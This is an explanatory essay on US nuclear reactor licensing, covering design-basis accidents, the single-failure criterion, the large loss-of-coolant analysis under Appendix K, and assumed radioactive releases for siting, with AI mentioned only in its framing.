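# Design-basis accidents and the single-failure criterion in reactor licensing, and whether general-purpose AI can have a counterpart

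## How US reactor licensing demonstrates safety against listed accidents

A design-basis accident is a postulated accident that a nuclear power plant must withstand within set limits. Operating a commercial reactor in the United States requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and applicants have traditionally qualified in large part by analyzing a list of such accidents one at a time. In each analysis, the applicant also assumes a failure in the safety equipment, to meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job even when any one of its components fails. Because the list is finite and the ways a plant can go wrong may not be, people have long asked what makes such a list good enough. The same question has more recently come up for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task and that people can put to uses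 their developer did not choose.

Basic reactor physics explains which accidents are on the list. Uranium fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flows past them to carry heat away. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds of entering the core, a rapid shutdown called a scram. Radioactive decay continues to produce heat long afterwards, so operators must keep cooling the reactor after shutdown. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common US type, the water that touches the fuel stays liquid in a closed circuit. Steam generators transfer its heat to a secondary circuit that drives the turbine. A boiling-water reactor makes its steam in the core.

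Three nested barriers separate the fuel from the public: the cladding, the steel boundary of the cooling circuit, and the containment building. They are an example of defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one.

### The applicant's burden

The applicant has to show that the plant is safe, and the NRC does not have to prove otherwise. In hearings, the NRC's *Burden of proof* regulation places the burden on the applicant unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. If a developer wants a reactor design certified before anyone orders one, eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information* requires the application to let the Commission reach a final conclusion on all safety questions about the design before certifying it.

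The applicant makes its case in a safety analysis report, which describes the facility and presents its design bases and operating limits, according to eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report*. The NRC defines design bases as the functions that a piece of equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. Some of those values come from accident analysis. For example, a postulated pipe break can determine how much water an emergency pump must deliver. The accident list is therefore used to size equipment as well as to test the finished plant.

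NRC staff then check the report against the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (NUREG-0800, 2007), whose Chapter 15 deals with accidents. The plan does not bind applicants, who may use other methods if they identify each departure and explain why the alternative still satisfies the regulations.

In October 2026, as part of a recent push for faster licensing, the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants draw on earlier Department of Energy or Department of War authorizations of demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still demonstrate compliance themselves and identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety.

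### From a postulated event to a pass or a fail

The analysis begins with a choice of initiating events, the first faults or disturbances in an accident. Chapter 15 sorts them into seven families by their effect on the plant. The examples below come from the 2007 plan and from the section titles in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*.

| Family | Example | Main worry |
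| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in heat removal by the secondary system | Break in a steam pipe | Colder water speeds up the chain reaction |
| Decrease in heat removal by the secondary system | Loss of normal feedwater | Heat and pressure build up |
| Decrease in coolant flow | Seizure of a coolant pump's rotor | Fuel overheats |
| Reactivity and power distribution anomalies | Ejection of a control rod | Power surges in part of the core |
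| Increase in coolant inventory | Emergency cooling starts when nobody needs it | Overpressure, or a rise in power |
| Decrease in coolant inventory | Break in a pipe that carries reactor coolant | The core loses its water |
| Radioactive release from a subsystem or component | Dropped spent-fuel cask | Radioactivity escapes from outside the core |

According to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* section on accidents that add too much water to the reactor coolant, the injected water can raise the power and damage fuel, depending on its boron content and temperature. Boron matters because pressurized-water reactors dissolve it in the coolant to absorb neutrons.

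Because the list groups events by effect, it can cover causes that nobody foresaw. An analysis of a sudden loss of coolant flow applies whatever made the pump stop, so long as the real loss is no worse than the analyzed one and the remaining equipment still works. Within each group, the analyst looks for the limiting cases, those that come closest to breaking a limit, and can then set the milder ones aside. One event may need several calculations. In the NRC's example of a turbine trip, one set of assumptions gives the highest pressure and another gives the smallest margin against overheating the fuel.

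The event families must still fit the plant. In *Accident Analyses*, a chapter for a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, the applicant works through the NRC's table of representative events and explains which entries do not apply. For instance, the reactor's steam supply system has no pressure regulators, so a regulator failure cannot disturb the steam flow. The draft revision of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023) explicitly directs reviewers to check that the applicant has also searched systematically and comprehensively for initiating events, based on the features of that plant and its site.

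Each event also gets a frequency class. Anticipated operational occurrences are disturbances that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as a loss of power from the grid. Postulated accidents are events they do not expect to happen. The term "design-basis event" covers both, although its exact meaning differs between NRC rules. The limits are stricter for anticipated occurrences. Pressure must stay below 110 percent of the design value, the cladding must stay intact, and the disturbance must not grow into an accident unless an independent fault also occurs. For a pressurized-water reactor, the cladding limit requires a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that no insulating layer of steam forms on the fuel. After a postulated accident, the NRC tolerates damaged fuel, but radiation doses beyond the site must stay within guidelines and the accident must not disable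 the systems needed to cope with it. Pipe breaks have further limits, including one on cladding temperature.

The analyst next assumes pessimistic starting conditions, with the reactor at an unfavorable point in its permitted operating range, instruments reading with their full error, and protection systems acting after their longest expected delay. Choosing these assumptions takes some thought because, as Basic and Vrbanic (2015) point out in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, an assumption that is pessimistic for one system can be optimistic for another.

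In the analysis, the applicant may generally credit only safety-related equipment, which the NRC holds to the strictest quality requirements. An ordinary pump gets no credit even if it would very probably keep running, though reviewers may accept it as a backup if the applicant justifies it. The applicant also assumes whichever single failure in the credited equipment would make the outcome worst. The applicant then uses a computer model to simulate the event from the first fault to a stable state, and compares the calculated pressures, temperatures and doses with the limits. The analysis passes if every value meets its limit, and the difference between the value and the limit is the margin.

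### What counts as a single failure

Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a single failure as an occurrence that "results in the loss of capability of a ..." (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, as of August 2026). The component may be active, such as a pump that must start or a valve that must close, or passive, such as a pipe or tank that must stay intact. The system must be designed to keep its safety function if any one active component fails while the passive ones work, and if any one passive component fails while the active ones work.

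Under the single-failure criterion, several failures that follow from one occurrence count as one. Without that provision, if two emergency pumps drew power from the same switchboard, a designer could call the loss of both a double failure and ignore it. With it, the switchboard's failure is the single failure, and the design does not pass. But the provision helps only where the analyst has spotted the connection. The NRC's *Item C-13* records its advisory committee's concern about multiple failures whose consequences and probabilities cannot be predicted using the criterion. The first it lists is identical components failing together under the same conditions. This is called common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause.

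The definition is still incomplete for fluid systems. Designers should assume that passive components in electric systems can fail, but the conditions under which they should assume this for fluid systems are "under development," according to a footnote. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, included the same footnote in *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the 1971 notice that adopted the appendix, and the wording has barely changed in 55 years. The appendix's introduction still calls the criteria "not yet complete" and lists passive failures in fluid systems among the unresolved issues, along with systematic, nonrandom failures of redundant equipment.

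NRC guidance and an industry standard partly fill this gap, so an applicant can work out what the NRC staff expect, though not from the regulation alone. NRC guidance on the contents of safety analysis reports calls for applicants to consider passive failures in the emergency cooling system during long-term cooling, when water may have to circulate for a long time after an accident. The industry standard, *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems*, treats both active and passive failures on the basis of accepted practice. Basic and Vrbanic report that under the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach, by contrast, designers must allow for a passive failure unless they can justify, with high confidence, that it is very unlikely. US review guidance has been narrower. The 2007 review plan called for considering the most limiting single *active* failure,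 but the 2023 draft drops the word "active."

### Two pumps

Suppose that either of two pumps can deliver enough water to cool the core after a pipe break. The criterion requires the applicant to assume that one of them does not start and to show that the other is enough. The same test applies to everything the pumps depend on. If both draw water through one valve and that valve fails shut, neither pump can cool the core.

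Two pumps may still be too few. According to Basic and Vrbanic, a safety system must cope with the assumed single failure as well as any failures that the accident causes and any that tests cannot detect. If the broken pipe floods the room that houses the first pump, the analyst counts that pump as lost before applying the single-failure criterion. The analyst must then assume that the second pump fails too, so the plant needs a third.

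The criterion provides redundancy. Nie, Stretch and colleagues (2006), in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor*, describe its purpose as protection against random failures. In a hypothetical example, if each of two redundant pumps fails independently on one demand in 100, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. The criterion does not require the plant to survive that unrelated double failure, however bad the result would be.

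Now suppose one of the two pumps is out for repair 2 percent of the time, or about a week a year. During that week the plant relies on a single pump, and the chance of having no cooling when it is needed is one in a hundred. Averaged over the year, the chance is about three in 10,000, and two-thirds of it comes from the repair week. The design still meets the criterion, because the analysis starts from a plant with both pumps in service. Appendix A addresses equipment out of service for the protection system, the instruments and logic that trigger a scram, but it has no equally general rule for pumps. Operating limits restrict pump outages instead. Basic and Vrbanic describe international guidance that lets operators run with a component out of service only for a limited time, after which they must take the plant to a safer state, for instance by shutting it down.

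US reactor licensing only partly accounts for operator error. The definition of a single failure concerns components, so it does not cover an operator who switches off a working pump. The NRC's review plan does list a single operator error among the initiating events, and reviewers check that the applicant has considered such errors. But the definition does not require the designer to assume an operator error in addition to a component failure.

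Operators can also make mistakes while equipment is out of service. The NRC's *Multiple Equipment Failures in Safety-Related Systems* (1979), a letter to all pressurized-water reactors, describes a monthly test at one plant. With one of the safeguards trains in test mode, the operator entered the signal that the test required and, by mistake, a second one indicating a main steam line break. The second signal triggered isolation of the steam lines, and the plant unnecessarily scrammed and injected emergency cooling water.

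### Analysis without probabilities

The method is a form of deterministic analysis, in which the analyst assumes that an accident happens and calculates the outcome with conservative rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines deterministic regulation as methods that assess safety without considering the probability or frequency of events. An early NRC staff draft gives the example of a pipe break combined with an assumed loss of either on-site or off-site power and a single active failure. Someone still has to judge whether an event is frequent enough to count as an anticipated occurrence rather than a postulated accident, but no estimated failure rate enters the calculation that follows.

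When the Atomic Energy Commission proposed its design criteria in 1967 and adopted them in 1971, it had little choice but to use pessimistic assumptions in place of failure rates. Commercial plants were few and young, and the accidents that mattered most had not happened. Suppose a fleet had run for 100 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a large pipe break. At 95 percent confidence, that record would rule out only break rates above about three per hundred reactor-years, and such a break ought to be thousands of times rarer than that. The first probabilistic study of accident risk at US plants did not come out in final form until 1975. Without knowing how often a pump or pipe would fail, a regulator could still require the plant to survive the failure and could check the applicant's calculation. However, the single-failure criterion therefore treats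 a component that fails once in a hundred demands the same as one that fails once in a million.

The list excludes beyond-design-basis events, which are more severe or less likely than those the plant's safety equipment was designed for. The NRC explains in the 2023 draft that designers did not fully consider events such as multiple independent failures because they judged them too unlikely. Operating experience has since led the agency to require protection against a few of these events, including the loss of all alternating-current power. Analysts usually study them using best-estimate inputs instead of the pessimistic ones used for design-basis accidents.

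Which accidents belong in the design basis is a decision, and engineers have disagreed about it. One contested case is a disturbance that requires a scram (a rapid shutdown) when the scram system fails completely. In an early draft, NRC staff took the view that this should be a design-basis accident. The NRC's 2007 review plan places it beyond the design basis because it involves the complete failure of a protection system that already meets the single-failure criterion. The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add definitions of both kinds of event to Part 50.

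## The large pipe break: one listed accident worked from start to finish

The sudden break of the largest pipe carrying reactor coolant has shaped emergency cooling in US plants more than any other accident on the list. It is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break or a stuck-open valve lets cooling water escape from the reactor. Analysts assume a double-ended break, where the pipe snaps through and water pours out of both ends, though no commercial reactor has ever had one.

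A large pressurized-water reactor typically has four cooling loops. In each, a pipe called the hot leg carries heated water from the reactor vessel to a steam generator, and a pump returns it through the cold leg. The water then flows down the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap along the vessel wall, and rises through the core. The *US-APWR Design Control Document*, which contains the safety analysis for a four-loop Mitsubishi design, puts the break in a cold leg between the pump and the vessel, because a break there demands the most from the emergency cooling system. In most plants emergency water enters on the cold-leg side of the core, so some of it can run out of the break without cooling any fuel.

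Accumulators and injection pumps supply the emergency water. The accumulators, one for each loop, are tanks of borated water under gas pressure. They empty into the cold legs without electricity once the reactor's pressure drops below their own. The injection pumps need electricity, and the analysis assumes that the plant loses grid power at the moment of the break. This assumption makes the accident worse because the main coolant pumps slow down sooner and the injection pumps have to wait for emergency generators.

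### The first few minutes

Blowdown takes roughly the first 25 seconds, though timings vary between plants. The water starts at about 2,250 pounds per square inch (psi), which keeps it liquid at around 600°F. When the pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and the water flashes to steam. Flow through the core reverses as water rushes toward the break, steam blankets the fuel rods, and the cladding heats up quickly because the fuel inside it is far hotter than the coolant. The chain reaction stops almost at once because it needs liquid water to slow the neutrons, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat. According to the *US-APWR Design Control Document*, the pumps in the unbroken loops may push water up through the core again for a while, until steam gets into them and makes them ineffective. In that design, the accumulators begin to empty when the pressure falls to 600 psi.

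Refill takes about ten more seconds, as accumulator water fills the bottom of the vessel up to the lower end of the core. Almost nothing cools the fuel during this time, and its temperature rises nearly as fast as it would if the fuel were perfectly insulated.

During reflood, which lasts a few minutes, water rises into the core and boils violently against the hot cladding. The rising steam and droplets cool the top of the core somewhat before the water reaches it. The rods quench from the bottom, so the hottest point moves upward. By now the injection pumps have started, and they take over as the accumulators run out.

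After that, the core needs cooling for as long as its decay heat lasts, and pumps recirculate the water that has spilled into the containment. This long-term cooling depends on the operators as well as on automatic equipment. Boiling leaves boric acid behind in the core, and after a cold-leg break the injected water does little to flush it out. If enough acid came out of solution, it could interfere with cooling, so the operators redirect some of the water to the hot legs at a time set by analysis.

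### How the accident came to dominate design

Until the mid-1960s, US regulators treated the containment building as a last barrier that would hold even if the core melted. According to Walker's history of US nuclear regulation, *Containing the Atom* (1992), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards began to doubt this in the summer of 1966. This expert panel was reviewing two large plants, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. Larger cores produce more decay heat, and vendors had not enlarged their containments in proportion. A molten core might melt through the vessel and then the concrete floor, or react with water and burst the building.

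This was a serious problem for defense in depth. If a melted core could break the containment, the three barriers were not independent, because a failure of emergency cooling could defeat them one after another.

The committee drafted a letter asking for more reliable emergency cooling and for designs that could withstand a melted core if that cooling failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which at the time both regulated and promoted nuclear power, worried about the public reaction and persuaded the committee to hold the letter back while a task force studied the issue. William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force, and half of its 12 members came from industry. In its October 1967 report, the task force conceded that the containment might not survive a meltdown, but it expressed confidence in existing emergency cooling and recommended only a "small-scale, tempered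 effort" on designs that could cope with molten fuel. From then on, protecting the public depended mainly on keeping the core from melting.

There was little evidence that emergency cooling would do this. In late 1970, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a model core nine inches long (a real one is 12 feet), let the water escape, and turned on the emergency supply. Steam pressure held the water back, and about 90 percent of it left through the break without reaching the core. As Walker notes, the model had only one loop, which gave the water fewer ways to get around the obstruction, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the researchers had not expected the result, which cast doubt on the calculations that vendors and regulators were relying on. Tests at Oak Ridge showed that cladding could swell more than industry experiments had indicated. It could also turn brittle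 well below the 2,700°F that vendors considered safe, after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria, including a temperature limit of 2,300°F, before its internal task force had finished studying the question. Walker attributes the haste mainly to politics: more than 50 plant applications were under review, and the AEC wanted to reassure its licensing boards. The attempt failed, and that December the board for Indian Point II announced that it lacked enough information to grant an operating license.

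The AEC decided to hold a public hearing on the criteria. According to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, one motive was to keep the emergency cooling question from obstructing the licensing of individual plants. The hearing began in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), who were among the critics, the board that took the evidence consisted of AEC employees. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. Sessions ran on and off until July 1973, and the AEC published its final rule in January 1974.

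### Five limits and the reasons for them

The rule is still in force, with amendments, as section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets five limits on the calculated course of the accident.

| Limit | Physical reason |
| --- | --- |
| Cladding stays at or below 2,200°F | Hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the metal gets hotter, and the metal absorbs oxygen and turns brittle. |
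| Oxidation nowhere exceeds 17 percent of the cladding's thickness | Heavily oxidized cladding can shatter when water suddenly cools it. |
| Hydrogen stays at or below 1 percent of what the cladding around the fuel would give off if all of it reacted | Hydrogen from the reaction can burn or explode in the containment. |
| The core keeps a shape that water can cool | Swollen or broken rods can block the channels between them. |
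| Core temperature stays low and decay heat is removed for as long as necessary | Fuel that has quenched will heat up again if cooling stops. |

The rule limits both temperature and oxidation because brittleness depends on how hot the metal gets and how long it stays hot. Cladding is typically a little over half a millimeter thick, so 17 percent of its thickness is about a tenth of a millimeter. The rule treats all the oxygen the metal absorbs as though it had formed oxide. If the analysis predicts that a rod will burst, the analyst must also count oxidation on the inside surface.

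Specialists still argue over these numbers. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on how many fuel rods may rupture: 1 percent in a small break and 10 percent in a large one. Meyer was mainly concerned that fuel that has been in the reactor for a long time can crumble and spill out of a ruptured rod, which the present limits do not prevent. The NRC denied the petition in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) because it preferred a risk-informed approach. It also had reasonable assurance that any spill would be too limited to threaten cooling on a large scale if fuel is used no longer than current licenses allow. Yet the NRC's 2026 licensing proposal would add requirements on fuel fragmentation and dispersal to the rules for more highly enriched fuel.

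A broader revision has stalled. NRC staff drafted new criteria after research identified additional ways for cladding to become brittle, but the Commission returned the draft to the staff in April 2024. The limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent are easy to check against, but their reliability depends on the understanding of fuel damage behind them, which has advanced since 1974.

### Pessimism by rule

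An optimistic model could pass a bad plant, so the AEC also regulated the calculation. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* specifies how to build a conservative model. It has about 40 required and acceptable features, by the NRC's count, and at first applicants had no other option. Some of the main assumptions are:

- The reactor has been running continuously at 102 percent of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error.
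- Decay heat from fission products is 20 percent higher than in a draft industry standard of 1971, and the standard's own values assume that the reactor has been running forever.
- Emergency water injected while steam is sweeping it past the core during blowdown counts as lost.
- Once boiling has blanketed part of a rod with steam, that part cannot return to efficient boiling until reflood, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.
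- While the water level rises more slowly than one inch per second, only steam cools the fuel above it.
- The reaction between steam and zirconium never runs short of steam.

The first two assumptions multiply together. If a reactor produces 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power and its decay heat has fallen to 3 percent of that, the decay heat is 102 megawatts. The analyst has to account for 1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224 times as much, or about 125 megawatts.

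The origin of some of these numbers is unclear. When the NRC reconsidered the 2 percent power margin, it found no explicit basis for the figure in the record of the 1974 rule, according to a passage quoted in *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, submitted by NEI, the industry's trade association. Applicants may now assume a smaller margin if they show that it covers the error in their instruments.

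In 1988 the NRC began to allow a second method, in which applicants use a realistic model, estimate its uncertainty, and show a high probability of staying within the limits. In the Federal Register notice that proposed the change, Commissioner Asselstine warned that it would let plants run at higher power, which would increase the radioactive material a meltdown could release by 5 to 10 percent. Pessimistic assumptions about the listed accident had also limited the consequences of accidents that were not on the list, and a more accurate analysis would remove some of that protection. When the NRC revised the power assumption in 2000, most plants' analyses still followed Appendix K.

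### The search for the worst single failure

Appendix K requires the analyst to credit only the emergency cooling equipment that remains "after the most damaging single failure," and identifying that failure takes some work.

Consider a simplified four-loop plant with two emergency diesel generators. Each generator powers a high-pressure injection pump, a low-pressure injection pump, and a pump that sprays water into the containment to bring its pressure down. One cold leg breaks, and that loop's accumulator empties straight out through the break. The grid is down as well. Neither of these losses uses up the single failure, because the break causes the first and the analysis assumes the second separately. The analyst then compares candidates:

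| Equipment still useful | No further failure | One generator fails | One low-pressure pump fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulators | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| High-pressure pumps | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Low-pressure pumps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Containment spray pumps | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The generator failure may not be the hotter case, even though it takes out three pumps instead of one. After a large break, the pressure falls so far that most of the water comes from the low-pressure pumps, which can deliver much more than the others, and one of them keeps working in both cases. Which case is hotter may then depend on the sprays.

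During reflood, the weight of the water standing in the downcomer drives steam from the core around the loops to the break. When the sprays lower the containment pressure, the steam expands. At half the pressure, a pound of steam takes up about twice as much room, so the same weight of water drives fewer pounds of steam out of the core. Steam backs up above the fuel, and the water in the core rises more slowly. Because the pump failure leaves both sprays running, it can produce hotter cladding than the generator failure, even though it disables less equipment.

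eCFR's text of Appendix K deals with this by requiring the pressure calculation to include every installed system that reduces containment pressure. If the applicant combines that with a failed generator, the calculation has the fewest injection pumps and the full set of sprays. This could not happen in the simplified plant, since the failed generator would take one spray pump with it, but it is at least as severe as either real case.

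Under NRC guidance, the search must also cover any fault or operator error that moves an electrically operated, manually controlled valve to a harmful position. The guidance calls for a list of the valves that the plant must disconnect from power so that a stray signal or mistaken command cannot move them.

An accident model can make extra safety equipment look harmful. McGuire, a four-loop plant in North Carolina, had an extra system that injected water into the top of the reactor vessel. In *Responses to NRC Staff Questions About UHI Removal at McGuire*, Rahe (1986) reported that the calculated peak temperature was higher with the system installed than without it. Rahe attributed this to unrealistic and highly conservative specifications in the model. A best-estimate simulation of a four-loop plant in which cooling water also reached the core from the top of the vessel gave a peak of only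 1,155°F, eight seconds after the break.

Conservative rules can therefore still lead to a less safe design. They may well overstate the temperature in every design, but they can overstate it by different amounts and so rank the designs wrongly. An engineer trying to lower the calculated temperature could then remove something useful.

### What a pass is worth

At Palo Verde, a pressurized-water plant in Arizona, the calculated peak temperature for the limiting break was 2,110°F, 90 degrees below the limit. Appendix K requires analysts to repeat the calculation with the break area multiplied by at least three factors between 0.6 and 1.0. The worst factor there was 0.8, so the break that came closest to the oxidation limit did not have the greatest flow.

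The 90-degree margin is less thin than it sounds because it comes on top of the pessimistic assumptions. Regulators can also keep checking it after the plant is licensed. Section 50.46 holds applicants and plant owners to a number, which few safety arguments do. If they find that errors or changes in the model add up to more than 50°F, they must tell the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other corrective action.

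The best argument for the method is that one severe calculation can cover many accidents. Engineers call an accident enveloping if a plant that survives it will also survive a range of milder ones. As with other events on the list, the cause doesn't matter so long as it leaves the emergency equipment working. The analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the break, because the regulation's text in the eCFR requires calculations for enough different sizes and locations to give assurance that the most severe has been included. Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011) simulated cold-leg breaks of different sizes in a three-loop Westinghouse plant and found that the larger ones brought the cladding closer to its temperature limit.

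This works because the diameter of a plant's largest pipe limits how fast water can escape through a broken pipe, and the designer can build for that maximum rate. But a rupture of the reactor vessel would make a bigger hole, and emergency cooling might be useless. Walker recounts that the advisory committee raised this problem in 1965, over strong protests from industry. The AEC responded with stricter criteria for making and inspecting vessels, but did not require plants to survive a rupture. The envelope therefore excludes vessel rupture, and it holds only if vessels are as reliable as the AEC judged them to be.

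The large-break analysis also covers other accidents only in the ways that the large break is more severe. Small breaks can leave the reactor pressure too high for the accumulators to inject water, so they need a separate analysis. Regulators test the containment and the site against an assumed radioactive release much larger than the large-break analysis would predict.

Industry complained instead that the accident was unrealistic. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, told regulators in 1968 that "things don't break that way." This hardly matters for setting a ceiling, but it does matter if preparing for an extremely unlikely break makes the plant worse at handling likelier ones, and there is some evidence of that. Emergency diesels have to start within 10 seconds because of the large break, and the NRC has identified better diesel reliability as a potential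 benefit of dropping that requirement. Containment sprays that start early also use up stored water that the core may need later, so the plant has to switch sooner to water from the containment floor, where debris can obstruct the flow. Considerations like these motivated the proposed alternative rule, 50.46a.

Critics at the hearings thought the test was too weak because nobody had validated the computer codes against realistic experiments and some of the models were optimistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists had already called the codes "highly inadequate" in 1971, and members of the AEC's own task force on emergency cooling also considered them unproven on key safety issues. Researchers at Oak Ridge doubted that even the 2,300°F limit would always prevent brittle cladding. The 1974 rule partly met these objections by lowering the temperature limit, but the experiments needed to validate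 the codes were still missing.

Later experiments at the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho used a working 50-megawatt reactor scaled to behave like a four-loop plant. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) summarizes the results. Researchers broke the cooling circuit with a nuclear core in place, under conditions that came progressively closer to the licensing assumptions. Cladding temperatures stayed well below the licensing limit. Only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core, compared with the 90 percent lost in the 1970 tests. The emergency system worked even when the researchers deliberately degraded it.

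Most of the LOFT tests also showed a new effect, a surge of water that cooled the rods during blowdown, long before reflood, and removed much of the heat stored in the fuel. The researchers suspected their instruments at first, since thermocouples attached to the outside of a rod can act as cooling fins, but further experiments confirmed the effect was real. It disappeared only when they cut power to the main coolant pumps at the moment of the break and disconnected the flywheels that keep the pumps turning.

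These results are good evidence against the fear that emergency cooling would simply fail, but they are a weaker answer to the complaint about the codes, which had missed the early cooling. In this case the error was on the safe side, because it made the accident look worse than it was, but the critics were right that the codes could not yet predict what would happen. LOFT had about one-seventieth of the power of a large commercial reactor, so applying its results to a real plant still requires a code. When Modro and colleagues reviewed calculations with newer codes in 1989, the codes reproduced the flow of water fairly well but still got the cladding temperatures during blowdown wrong.

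## The assumed release: bounding consequences without listing causes

The emergency cooling analysis aims to show that the core will not melt. In a second demonstration, the applicant assumes that it has melted, that a large share of its radioactive material has entered the containment building, and that a little of this leaks out. The applicant then has to show that a person at the edge of the site would stay within a dose limit. Unlike the cooling analysis, which depends on a list of events, this demonstration depends on an upper bound on what any event could release, so how the material got into the building doesn't matter. Engineers call the assumed release a source term, which covers how much material escapes from the fuel, in what form and when.

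### From a credible accident to a fixed release

In the 1950s, regulators had to judge a proposed site before designers had settled many of the plant's details. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) describes the practice that developed. The analyst worked through the foreseeable accidents, then postulated a "maximum credible accident," whose hazard no other credible accident would exceed. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually the complete rupture of a major pipe, followed by melting of the fuel.

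Nobody could say in numbers what "credible" meant. DiNunno and colleagues quote a 1957 government study in which some experts refused to estimate the likelihood of a major accident because they thought such a figure would be meaningless. All agreed that the likelihood was exceedingly low.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first proposed siting criteria in May 1959. Most commenters opposed them, according to the AEC's *Notice of Proposed Guides*, because the limits seemed partly arbitrary and had too little experimental data behind them. A second version in 1961 was better received, but many people objected to an appendix that calculated distances for a hypothetical reactor. They feared that its numbers would become rigid and that regulators would favor remote sites over engineered safeguards. The AEC removed the calculation from the rule and published it separately as the report by DiNunno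 and colleagues, known as TID-14844.

The final rule appears in the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962). Under it, applicants were to assume a release from a major accident, either derived from possible events or simply "hypothesized for purposes of site analysis," so long as no credible accident would be more hazardous. An applicant who chose the second option did not have to explain how the accident could happen.

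TID-14844 assumes that all of the noble gases (xenon and krypton) enter the containment, along with 50 percent of the halogens, chiefly iodine, and 1 percent of the solids. This release contains about 15 percent of the core's radioactivity. TID-14844 also assumes that half of the released iodine then sticks to surfaces and that the building leaks 0.1 percent of its airborne contents per day.

These figures came partly from existing practice. DiNunno and colleagues called the quantity released in a real accident "unpredictable," and they wanted a method whose distances would roughly match those at sites the AEC was already accepting. They compared the method's distances with the actual ones at 15 reactors. For Dresden in Illinois, the method required half a mile between the reactor and the site boundary, which was the actual distance. For a Consolidated Edison plant, it required 0.48 miles,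 and the actual distance was 0.30. A close match would have shown that the method was consistent with earlier decisions, but not that those decisions were safe.

### The 25 rem limit

The 1962 rule set two limits, 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, where the body concentrates iodine. The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted by biological effect. Americans receive about 0.31 rem a year from natural sources, so 25 rem is roughly 80 years of natural exposure.

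The limits applied at two distances. They covered the dose a person would receive in the first two hours on the boundary of the exclusion area, which the plant's owner controls, and the dose a person would receive at the outer edge of a larger "low population zone" during the whole time the radioactive cloud took to pass.

The AEC took the 25 rem figure from the emergency dose that radiation workers could receive once in a lifetime. It stressed that neither limit was an acceptable dose for the public. Both were reference values for comparing sites, set on the assumption that a serious accident was very unlikely.

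The rule added a third distance. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the edge of the low population zone. The AEC required this partly because accidents worse than the supposed upper limit were conceivable, and a large town might be impossible to protect if one happened. For a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, less than half the output of many later plants, the three distances came to 0.88, 13.3 and 17.7 miles.

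### What replaced the 1962 release

In 1995 the NRC published new source terms based on research into severe accidents. It decided that the 1962 release still protected the public adequately, so existing plants did not have to redo their analyses. Section 50.67 of its regulations, adopted in 1999, lets them switch if they choose. The section contains no release fractions. Those are in Regulatory Guide 1.183, which the NRC first issued in 2000 and revised in 2023. The proposed second revision is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026). Its totals for pressurized-water reactors differ from the 1962 values most sharply for some of the solids:

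| Material | Share entering containment, 1962 | Share entering containment, 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noble gases | 100% | 96% |
| Iodine | 50% | 59% |
| Cesium and similar metals | 1% | 50% |
| Tellurium group | 1% | 56% |
| Strontium and barium | 1% | 0.3% |

The 1962 method also assumed that the whole release was in the building from the start. In the 2026 draft, the release begins after 30 seconds and continues for more than five hours, which can justify slower-closing valves. The draft assumes that most of the iodine is in particles of cesium iodide, while the older method treated it mainly as a gas. A single limit of 25 rem has replaced the separate limits for the whole body and the thyroid. It applies to the "total effective dose equivalent," which adds the dose from radiation outside the body to the dose from inhaled material, weighted by the sensitivity of each organ. At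 the site boundary, the analyst must now find the two-hour period with the highest dose, whenever it occurs.

### A dose at the fence

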